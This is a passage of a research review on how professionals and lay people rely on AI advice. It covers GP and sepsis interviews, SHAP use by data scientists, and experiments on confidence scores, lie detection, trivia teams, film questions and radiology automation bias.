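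The discussion centred on choosing an antidepressant for Janet, an invented patient with depression and several physical illnesses. She and her GP worry that the drug might interact with her other medicines. Participants described how they would normally choose a drug, then considered using the tool's output instead. For the nurses and pharmacists, the researchers switched to a decision about diabetes or blood pressure medicine, which was closer to their daily work.

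Eleven of the 20 would feel comfortable trusting the tool if it suggested a familiar course of action in line with usual practice. Others would be wary, especially of an unfamiliar suggestion. Nine said they would have more confidence if the tool explained its rationale, again especially for an unfamiliar suggestion. Eleven thought the tool could ease the burden of deciding and reinforce decisions they were unsure about. Each figure counts only the people who raised that point, so the others may have disagreed or not mentioned it.

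One GP expected to trust the tool highly, assuming it had passed the proper checks before reaching the surgery. "I don't double check it," the GP said, because checking would "do away with the value of it". A trainee GP would check, and feared that relying on the tool would lead to "lazy clinical practice".

The GP has a point, because a doctor who works out every answer independently saves no time by using the tool. Sixteen participants said people would not use the tool unless it was simple to use and fit into existing record systems, and sixteen wanted an experienced clinician to oversee every decision. At least 12 people must have asked for both, which may not be possible in a ten-minute consultation.

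Trusting a tool's suggestions only when they are familiar is a weak safeguard. If a doctor's usual drug is wrong for a particular patient, a matching recommendation won't reveal the mistake. One GP mentioned that sertraline, a common antidepressant, might cause bleeding when combined with aspirin. If a doctor who usually prescribes sertraline overlooks a patient's aspirin, a tool that also fails to account for it and recommends sertraline won't alert them to the risk.

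### An unfamiliar suggestion and an unfamiliar case

The British and Portuguese answers may be compatible, because different things were unfamiliar. Cooper's participants were thinking about a kind of decision they made regularly, so an unfamiliar suggestion would conflict with an answer they already had. An agronomist looking at a rare disease may have no such answer. Perhaps experts tend to distrust an unfamiliar suggestion in a familiar case but defer to the AI when the case itself is unfamiliar.

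*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why experts scrutinize AI advice less in unfamiliar cases. According to its summary of earlier research, people's confidence in their own competence is the main influence on whether they take advice, and those who feel more capable defer less. That confidence can change from case to case, so a GP may feel like an expert on antidepressants and a beginner on eye injuries.

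Both reactions can also be reasonable. Let *c* be the share of cases of a certain type that a clinician gets right alone, and *a* the share that the tool gets right. Suppose that their errors are independent, that they disagree about a case, and that exactly one of them is right. Then

P(the clinician is right) = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *c*)]

The following numbers are illustrative.

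| Type of case | Clinician right | Tool right | Chance that the clinician is the one who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the clinician | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| New to the clinician, common in the training data | 40% | 80% | 14% |
| New to the clinician, rare in the training data | 40% | 30% | 61% |

Clinicians should question the tool in the top row but defer to the same tool in the middle row. In the bottom row, they have good reason to feel lost but still shouldn't defer, as the clinician and the tool would both be wrong in 42% of such cases. As with the 95% alerts, clinicians usually can't tell whether a case belongs in the middle or bottom row.

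### Sepsis advice that departs from the guidelines

An older study came close to testing reactions to unfamiliar suggestions in familiar cases. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to change the intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). All of them had treated sepsis before.

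The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that learns from past patients which doses are associated with better survival. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Each participant treated one patient without AI, one with a bare recommendation, one with a chart of the features that mattered most, and one with a chart comparing alternative treatments.

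Many were suspicious, as the distinction predicts. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said. Their suspicion may have been wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues point to some evidence that early vasopressors can help, and nobody could know which treatment would have been best for these patients.

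The most common response, however, was to negotiate. Twelve clinicians accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another. One decided to follow the advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. An agronomist deciding whether a vine has a disease has less room to negotiate, so the distinction between suspicion and deference may suit diagnosis better than treatment.

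Some clinicians did defer to the AI, but not because the disease was new to them. The three who accepted or rejected recommendations outright deferred in three of their nine decisions, mainly when they felt unsure. One was "ambivalent" about a patient and concluded, "We can do what the AI recommends." The same clinician flatly rejected a recommended vasopressor dose for another patient. Having no firm view of a case seems to be enough for a clinician to defer, however common the disease. That fits the view of 11 British participants that a tool could help with decisions they were unsure about.

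The clinicians' trust rarely depended on the type of patient. Even those who negotiated tended to bring the same level of trust or scepticism to every case. They responded to changes in the clinician's column of the table but not in the tool's column. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that developers should work with specialists to validate advice for particular types of patient, instead of leaving users to work out where a system is weak.

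Eleven of the clinicians wanted evidence that the AI didn't have. They would have gone to the bedside and raised the patient's legs or used ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One proposed doing this to settle a disagreement with the AI.

### Where the distinction fails

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. 75% said they would trust an AI recommendation for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would trust one for an undiagnosed emergency patient, and the same share would for a critically ill patient. If people defer to AI when they have no firm view of their own, trust should have been highest for the undiagnosed patients.

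Stakes probably matter here as well as familiarity. An error is harder to correct in a patient who is deteriorating, and some clinicians in the sepsis study were also more open to contrary advice when the patient seemed stable. Someone can be unsure and still refuse to defer because a mistake would be too harmful.

Yet five physicians and advanced practice providers from the same hospitals gave answers that fit the distinction. Darla and colleagues took them through an imagined case of septic shock. They were sceptical about AI for routine steps, such as the initial fluids and the choice of antibiotic, and more receptive for complex ones, such as ongoing fluids and steroids. This evidence is thin because the researchers agreed among themselves where to place the answers on a scale. The survey covered patients and the scenario covered single decisions, so a doctor could, without contradiction,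 distrust AI with a very sick patient and still want its advice on a question that no protocol settles.

Cooper's interviews conflict more directly with the distinction, which predicts that doctors will defer to AI in unfamiliar cases. The wary participants were cautious about suggestions that were unfamiliar "or outside their area of expertise", and a suggestion outside a doctor's expertise normally concerns an unfamiliar case. One GP had asked ChatGPT about managing eye injuries, a subject on which a GP might be expected to defer, and then sent the answers to an ophthalmologist friend, who thought some of them were a little dangerous.

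People who feel out of their depth can defer to another person instead of the AI. In another interview study, expert data scientists said they would look for earlier work or contact a specialist when faced with data from an unfamiliar field such as medicine or finance. But four of the seven less independent prescribers in Cooper's study expected to use the tool as an alternative to asking a senior clinician. A nurse explained that practice nurses often work alone and no longer have time to wait for a GP. How far people defer to AI in unfamiliar cases may therefore depend on whether they can reach a colleague.

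Clinicians can still find some reasons to doubt AI advice when they don't know the disease. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had eight physicians and six language models analyse nine cases, some rare, by questioning a simulated patient. They interviewed 11 other physicians about the quality of the analyses, and another 37 scored and ranked them. The physicians cared about how an analyst gathered evidence as well as the diagnosis. One objected that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. A doctor who had never treated tuberculosis might also notice that omission.

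The same standard can count against a correct answer. In a rare neurological case that most of the analysts got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis but without coherent reasoning to support it. The physicians who judged the analyses knew the diagnosis was right because they could see a reference answer. A doctor without one would have only the poor reasoning to judge by and might reject the diagnosis.

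Xu and colleagues also compared raters who specialised in the relevant field with those who didn't. If unfamiliarity led to deference, the non-specialists should have given higher scores. Their average scores were slightly higher on all seven criteria, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is a poor test of deference because the raters could see the reference answers and didn't need to defer. Raters agreed least in their scores on three cases involving rare conditions. But in their overall rankings, they agreed poorly on both a common heart condition and a rare disease, so rarity alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

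Outside medicine, *Offloading Score* (2026) describes people who used AI tools to build features they did not know how to build themselves. Five of them relied moderately or heavily on the tool but did not simply accept what it produced, and they could still recall well what the finished system contained. One went back and forth with the model while planning, to avoid being limited "to one line of thinking".

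The distinction is therefore useful mainly for describing when people are tempted to accept advice. People without a firm view of their own are more open to it, but high stakes, an available colleague or visibly missing evidence can keep them from accepting it.

### Curious novices and cautious experts

Users may also be unfamiliar with the tool itself. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they worked with SHAP, a popular feature-importance method. SHAP assigns each input a positive or negative share of a model's prediction. The participants explored a model that used features such as age, sex and ticket class to predict which Titanic passengers survived. They could use SHAP or write their own code, and then answered ten questions about the data and the model.

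The novices based their whole understanding on SHAP's charts and treated them as the truth about the data. They studied the charts closely and went back to them before answering. One misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive the Titanic, and took a single prediction as confirmation. Women in fact survived at a far higher rate, but the novice didn't draw on any outside knowledge of the disaster that would have corrected the mistake.

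The experts started from their own hypotheses and used SHAP, a tool meant to make models transparent, as an occasional check. Many distrusted it because they couldn't tell how it calculated its values. Several also blamed SHAP for signs of bias that came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that the charts had helped to expose the problem, while the others took the signs of bias as a reason to dismiss SHAP.

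The novices answered 81% of the questions correctly and the experts 74%. With so few people and such varied scores, the gap could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to the novices' closer reading of the charts. Both groups' confidence was roughly 6 out of 7. The questions tested how well people understood the model's outputs, so the result doesn't show that novices would do better when SHAP misled them.

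*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in decisions about tutoring. Novices more often accepted wrong suggestions, while experts sometimes rejected correct ones. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis that includes a study of scientists and AI developers, Simkute (2024) argues that experts tend either to over-rely on AI or to refuse it. Simkute proposes ongoing collaboration with the developers as a foundation, so that experts learn how a system works before they receive explanations of its outputs.

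Among clinicians, though, seniority was a poor predictor of who would scrutinize the advice. Both of the intensive care clinicians who accepted part of every recommendation were attending physicians, the most senior group. In Cooper's study, a trainee would double-check the tool's advice but a qualified GP would not. They seem to have made different assumptions about the tool. The GP supposed that somebody had already vetted it, while the trainee said it was hard to know how up to date it was.

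Other clinicians want that vetting done in their own workplace. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a senior cardiologist said a system must first be shown to work safely "in our patients and in our hospital". This is sensible if accuracy falls in new conditions, as it did for the plant disease and crop models. But local approval can give people a reason to stop checking, as the British GP's answer suggests.

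### What people can report about their own vigilance

Interviews are good for learning people's reasons. A switch rate could show that the British GP accepted the tool's advice, but not that the GP thought checking was a waste of the tool. Interviews also reveal norms, such as the wide agreement that a clinician should make the final decision, but how often people follow those norms is much harder to learn from interviews.

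One difficulty is that people often see over-reliance in others. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (Maas, Franssen and colleagues, 2025) analysed two hour-long focus groups with 22 professionals in the Netherlands, 16 clinical and six from AI. Some participants warned that highly confident outputs could influence decisions too strongly, especially when users lack the expertise to question them. The agronomists said something similar about rare diseases and scores of 95%, but they were talking about themselves. The most specific remark in the Dutch groups was about other people, and came from a clinician who saw "over-trust" among the young future doctors of the same generation.

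Other clinicians had similar worries. Three of the intensive care clinicians feared that a chart of other clinicians' choices would lead novices into common errors, and a British GP doubted that physician associates could judge the tool's output. At Emory, 79% of the clinicians surveyed agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks to patients. They may all be right, but if most people expect the problem to affect someone else, few will take precautions against it in their own work.

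People's reports of how AI advice affects them can also differ from their decisions. In the sepsis study, clinicians rated the AI 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when a chart of important features accompanied its recommendation, and they said this version increased their confidence more. Yet they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without the chart, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. A hospital that relied on a staff survey would therefore conclude that the chart had made a difference, even though treatment decisions might not have changed.

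AI advice can also influence clinicians without their reporting it. The clinicians' choices matched the treatment favoured by most attending physicians 63% of the time without AI and 50% with it, though the drop was not statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that treatment, only six followed the AI's recommendation exactly. If the drop was real, the advice may have changed some decisions even when clinicians didn't follow it, and a clinician who ends up disagreeing with the AI might sincerely say that it had no effect.

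*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cautions that people's reliance on AI may change even when the confidence they report does not. Long experience gave only partial protection in the mammogram experiment summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, though it is why many professionals are confident they would catch an error.

Vigilance is especially hard to predict because people don't usually notice when it lapses. In *Offloading Score*, the researchers measured how much people relied on AI tools and how well they remembered the results, then interviewed some of them about their wrong answers. Some had not known that certain features were in the system they had built. Others had asked for a "typical" version of a feature and never checked what they got. They could explain these lapses once the researchers showed them the errors, but could hardly have described them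 in advance. The clinicians who discussed Janet or the imagined septic shock had no such record to review.

The interview setting can also affect the answers. Cooper conducted all the interviews, and participants knew that Cooper was a GP and belonged to the team developing the tool. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people sound more positive about AI. But admitting to a fellow GP that one wouldn't double-check is unlikely to make a good impression, so that answer is more credible. Some participants in the Dutch focus groups were co-authors of the paper, and the groups began as brainstorming sessions for future collaboration and joint funding applications, so they were poorly suited to finding out whether clinicians would rather not use AI at all.

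Self-reports can be unreliable in experiments too. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance mostly measure users' expertise by asking them to rate it once, and they recommend observing behaviour instead. Naqvi's group first recruited participants through Reddit and LinkedIn. Almost everyone rated their own AI literacy highly, and 400 people also scored well on an objective test. But in interviews, most turned out to know much less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again.

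If how competent doctors feel determines whether they defer to AI, mistaken self-ratings affect diagnosis as well as the research. Doctors who overestimate their knowledge of a rare disease will treat it as a familiar case, and may reject the AI's correct diagnosis because they expected a different one.

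## Experiments on confidence scores and ready answers

The agronomists in the vineyard group predicted that a score of 95% would make them doubt a clean inspection. To test whether high scores make people defer, researchers have to vary the confidence and record what people do with the advice. The results so far conflict, partly because the experiments used "confidence" to mean different things. Some showed a percentage beside a single verdict, while another described how well someone had tested the system.

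### High scores and well-tested systems

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recruited 208 lay people online to assess eight claims, for example that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Participants saw a language model's true-or-false verdict on each claim with a certainty percentage, and they could open two short documents the model had used. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

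Participants used the verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. They were also slightly more confident in their own decisions when the certainty was high (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). High-certainty verdicts were no more accurate, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong at either level of certainty. But participants didn't know that, and it is reasonable to give a higher score more weight if nobody has said it is meaningless.

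The effect of high certainty on following wrong advice is less clear. Participants used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts and 73.4% of the right ones, but Warren and colleagues don't break these figures down by certainty. If high certainty raised acceptance equally for right and wrong verdicts, participants used about 44% of the wrong verdicts with high certainty and 28% of those with low certainty. This is only a guess, because the published averages fit any figure between 25% and 71% for wrong verdicts with high certainty.

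*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the paper's second author, reports the same experiment in its seventh chapter, with the same 208 people and the same figures, so the two count as one result. The thesis also lists the certainty level of every claim, which shows a weakness in the design, because each claim always came with the same level. The wrong verdicts with high certainty were about tea bags and the woodland of Lagan Valley in Northern Ireland, while those with low certainty were about Cristiano Ronaldo's armband and the top issue for college students. People may have accepted some verdicts more readily because they sounded plausible, whatever the score. A better test would show the same verdict with a high score to some people and a low one to others.

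The scores were also odd. Participants read, for instance, that the AI had judged a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty. On a true-or-false question, a 31% chance of being right would normally mean that the opposite verdict was more likely. The researchers had calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible verdicts, but their instructions described it as the system's confidence that the verdict was correct. Anyone who believed the instructions had good reason not to use the windmill verdict. At least two of the four high scores, 76% and 67%, were also well below the agronomists' 95%. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how low scores put people off than of how very high ones persuade them.

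The task may also have exaggerated the score's influence. When Warren and colleagues asked pilot participants only whether each claim was true, several focused on the documents and neglected the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. A professional with no time limit might behave more like the pilot participants.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, avoided the problem of fixed pairings by assigning the advice at random. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, asking them to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds,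 they then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

In this experiment's "high confidence" version, the researchers described the algorithm or analyst as having had "extensive testing and training" for the task. In the "low confidence" version, they said the testing and training were still going on. Neither version included a confidence score, so the descriptions were more like a hospital announcing that it has approved a tool than a percentage beside one diagnosis. The British GP who saw no need to double-check a properly vetted tool was relying on this kind of assurance.

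People switched their answer in 23% of all rounds with advice, and the better description of the AI raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's answer, leaving no reason to switch. The two should have matched about half the time, so people may have switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

The effect also depended on how well people had done during practice. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched in more than 25% of the rounds with AI advice, and the description of the AI made little difference. Those with a perfect score switched about 20% of the time when the AI was well tested and 16% when it wasn't, so they apparently took its testing into account. If professionals behave similarly, a warning that a system is still in testing would have the least effect on the people who most need it.

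The practice scores are a poor measure of skill. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5, while random guessing would average 2.5 and give a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Many of the "most accurate" participants were probably lucky. This matters less for a claim about self-confidence, because participants who answered correctly were told so even if they had guessed. Horowitz and Kahn therefore treat the score as a measure of self-confidence.

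The predicted rate of switching was highest, at 25%, among people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% among those with the least and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. They couldn't assign people a background in AI, so other differences between these groups may explain the pattern. The description of the AI's testing made more difference to people whose trust in AI was already above the median.

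### Confident advice that people resisted

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect of confidence. In the experiment, 373 lay people judged whether written statements about hospital stays, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. For each statement, they first saw an invented AI's judgment on a slider from −50 (confident that it was a lie) to +50 (confident that it was true), then gave their own on an identical slider. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 54% of the time and others that it was right 89% of the time, and set its verdicts to match those rates.

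Loconte and colleagues found that people moved further from the accurate AI's judgments when it was more confident, especially when it accused someone of lying. They had expected the opposite. On average, participants judged the writer 8 points more favourably than the 89% AI did when it was indecisive, and 26 points more favourably when it was very confident. With the 54% AI, the gap grew from 6 points to 40.

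The gap can grow even when participants accept the AI's verdict. If the AI is at −45 and a participant chooses −20, both rate the statement as a lie, but the participant is less sure. Adding the average gap to the middle of each confidence range gives a rough estimate of where participants set their sliders after an accusation.

| The AI's confidence that the statement was a lie | Middle of the AI's range | Participants' average, AI right 89% of the time | Participants' average, AI right 54% of the time |
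|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | −5 | +3 | +1 |
| Poorly confident | −14.5 | −3 | +1 |
| Moderately confident | −24.5 | −10 | −3 |
| Confident | −34.5 | −9 | −7 |
| Very confident | −45 | −19 | −6 |

On these estimates, a more confident accusation generally made people lean further towards "lie", though not as far as the AI. The participants' slider also started at zero, so anyone who moved it cautiously would end up far from an extreme score. "Reject" is therefore too strong a word for what the average participant did, and the experiment conflicts less with the fact-checking result than the paper's title suggests.

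People still resisted the AI's advice to some extent. A standard measure of how well judgments separate truth from lies is the chance that a truthful statement gets a higher score than a false one. It was 0.90 for the accurate AI alone but 0.76 for the people it advised, who would have done better to copy it. People advised by the inaccurate AI scored 0.57, not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54.

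Participants also treated accusations differently from verdicts of honesty. The size of their departures grew with the AI's confidence when it said "lie" but hardly changed when it said "true". Caution with the slider would affect both kinds of verdict, so it can't explain the difference. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. The agronomists, by contrast, thought a missed disease would be worse for them than a false alarm. People may find a confident score more persuasive when following it risks the error they fear less.

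Participants who thought they were better than the AI also departed further from its advice, with a correlation of 0.34. Even in the group with the 89% AI, the average participant rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, although lay people are hardly better than chance at spotting lies. Participants had nothing at stake, since the researchers did not reward accuracy and no real person would suffer from a false accusation.

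In another study, people largely ignored AI confidence scores, and they were right to. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments played by 23 experienced trivia players, who had competed for an average of 3.2 years. They formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates at a time. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and a short explanation before deciding what to submit.

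One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons the players gave. When teams revised their answers with AI help, they followed agreement between AI systems in 54.8% of decisions and their own knowledge in 35.0%. They relied on confidence scores in 2.2%, and those decisions were right only 52.3% of the time. One team chose an answer with a confidence score of 80% over one with 95% because the explanation for the lower-scored answer cited the text of the question, and that answer was correct.

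The players had several advantages over the fact-checkers. They saw two systems side by side, built by different people, and could notice that the same high score meant different things from each. They also saw some confident mistakes. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it. Agronomists who use a single system and seldom learn the final diagnosis would have fewer chances to discover that its scores are unreliable.

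The players deferred to the AI even though they ignored the confidence scores. In about half of the decisions, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had. In these cases, it adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right only 73.4% of the time. This was still a good strategy. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

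Agreement could also mislead teams. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. If one AI repeated a team's mistake, the team usually stuck with it, and the rate of under-reliance rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. A doctor who consults two systems could face the same problem, particularly if both learned from similar data and make similar errors.

The study was observational, so it can't rule out that the scores influenced the players more than they said. The players may have talked about the agreement between two answers but also been impressed by the two high percentages. In the sepsis study, the way clinicians described the AI's influence on them didn't match their decisions.

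### An answer without a score

An AI system can make people surer of themselves without displaying any confidence score. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

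In the first four experiments, only some participants could ask the AI for advice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Some participants in the later experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
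| Initial study, live AI on request | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat with prepared wrong answers, on request | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| With confidence ratings, on request | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| With reminders of the stakes, on request | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and most of the answers they gave instead were wrong. In the experiment with confidence ratings, participants without money at stake got 28% of the questions right on their own and 10% with AI, but their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

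Money helped a little, reducing the number of questions on which participants asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raising the share of right answers with AI from 10% to 17%. But with these stakes, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

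Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result, because the advice was wrong. But participants could still have been sensible to delegate, since they didn't know the researchers had deliberately picked questions the model would get wrong. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to such models would have good reason to expect a correct answer about a film.

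The results are more worrying for professionals with unfamiliar cases, because they often investigate further when they don't know the answer. An agronomist who can't identify a disease may send a sample to a laboratory, and a GP may ask a specialist. A plausible wrong answer could make either of them skip that step. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases and so wouldn't capture the harm, but an experiment that lets people decline to answer can detect it.

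### How a displayed score might act

People may treat a number as an authority, as some students seemed to do with the robot that displayed only numbers. The fact-checking result fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that people took the score as ordinary information about the verdict. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling participants how often the system is right at each score, which would also improve the planned vineyard experiments.

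The lie-detection experiment comes closest to such a test. The AI was right 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and Loconte and colleagues predicted that its confidence would have no effect. Yet the estimated effect of its verdicts of honesty on participants, calculated as in the table of accusations, rose from about +11 when it was indecisive to +22 when it was very confident. This is modest evidence that a high confidence score has some influence even when people know that the system is poor. However, some participants may have assumed that even a poor system is right when it is sure.

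The aircraft experiment suggests that people defer to advisers because they have been tested, not because of numbers, and that this applies to human advisers as well as machines. People switched about 24% of the time on the advice of a well-tested human analyst, however well they had done in practice. The trivia players are the main evidence that a number isn't persuasive in itself, at least among people who have seen high confidence scores turn out to be wrong.

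A high score may also lower people's confidence in their own judgment, as the agronomists predicted. None of the five studies tested this directly. The fact-checkers were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, and the film participants were far more confident with AI advice, but both groups were rating their final decisions. Those ratings don't rule out a loss of confidence, because a person can doubt their first answer and then feel sure of the AI's.

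The aircraft and lie-detection experiments suggest that people's opinion of their own ability affects how much they defer. But participants formed that opinion in practice rounds or before the experiment, so the AI's confidence didn't cause it. To test for that effect directly, researchers could ask people how sure they are of their first answer, show them the advice with a high or low confidence score, and then ask again how sure they are of that first answer.

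The third candidate is that a high score makes people look less hard for contrary evidence. Warren and colleagues found that written explanations had this effect. Of the people who saw only the verdict and the certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of those who also saw one of two kinds of written explanation. Over-reliance didn't noticeably increase. The three groups used 36%, 32% and 39% of the wrong verdicts, and these differences could be due to chance. The explanations quoted the documents, so people may have been able to spot some mistakes without opening them.

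The evidence on the score itself is only suggestive. Sun reports that participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the decisions for which they said they had used the documents, and in 64% of the others. Reading the documents may have made them more sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to read them. When participants didn't use the documents, they cited the AI's certainty as a basis for 40% of their decisions, compared with 31% overall. In some of these cases, they may have relied on the score instead of checking. The researchers recorded which documents people opened, so they could test this by comparing how often people opened them for claims with high and low certainty. However, each claim was always paired with the same score, so it would still be hard to separate the effect of the score from that of the claim.

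The trivia teams are a clearer example of a search that ended too soon. When a team's wrong answer matched one AI's, the team usually kept it, even though the other AI's correct answer was on the screen. Agreement with an AI, rather than a confidence percentage, seems to have persuaded them.

The film experiments suggest a simpler cause that doesn't depend on a confidence score. Once people see an answer, they may no longer ask whether they know enough to give one. If that is the main problem, improving the display of confidence, for example with colour coding, will solve only part of it. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary the AI's stated confidence, so they can't tell whether a low score would have brought back some of the missing "I don't know" answers. An experiment could test this by adding a score of 30% to the same wrong answers.

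The fact-checking, aircraft and lie-detection experiments used lay participants, and the film experiments tested no professional skill. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that there is no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. This is hard to accept because the average participant barely beat guessing during practice and, in Horowitz and Kahn's own data, those who did better deferred less. The trivia players were experienced, but they lost only points for a wrong answer.

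None of the studies recreates the situation of an agronomist who has inspected a vine, found nothing and must answer to the farmer. The studies are probably a better guide to what happens when professionals have no view of their own. A dermatologist who can't identify a lesion is in much the same position as a trivia team without an answer, except that the dermatologist won't be told the correct answer a minute later.

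## How far experience protects: mammograms and an unfamiliar disease

Most people in the experiments on confidence scores were amateurs at the task, so trained professionals might still catch mistakes that amateurs miss. Radiology is a good field for testing this, because researchers can show the same images to beginners and veterans and compare their answers with an agreed reading.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal findings to probable cancer and guides the next step, such as routine screening or a biopsy. The system suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40. The years of experience below come from AuntMinnie's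 *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the veterans gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the beginners, but they still got over half of these mammograms wrong. The beginners were also significantly more likely than either of the other two groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

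The radiologists' accuracy was 80% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice, but the researchers did not measure it without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging mentions in its report on the study. The radiologists would probably have scored below 80% without the help of correct suggestions, so the gap between the columns probably combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR either without a first answer from each radiologist.

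The suggestions also didn't come from a working AI system, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from AI. Their belief about the source may matter little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so it exaggerates the total harm. If a system were wrong about 5% of mammograms and radiologists reacted to its right and wrong suggestions as they did here, the inexperienced group would rate 77% of all mammograms correctly and the very experienced group 80%. At the study's 30% error rate, they rated 62% and 71% correctly. But radiologists might catch a smaller share of errors if they were rare, since a long run of good advice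 gives people more reason to stop checking.

### Aneurysms and a rotation in breast imaging

Very experienced readers did better in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak spots in arteries that can bulge and burst. They read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans.

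The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the site of a false alarm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. With AI, they also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, compared with 9 without it. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 certain readings to 14, a change that could be due to chance. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

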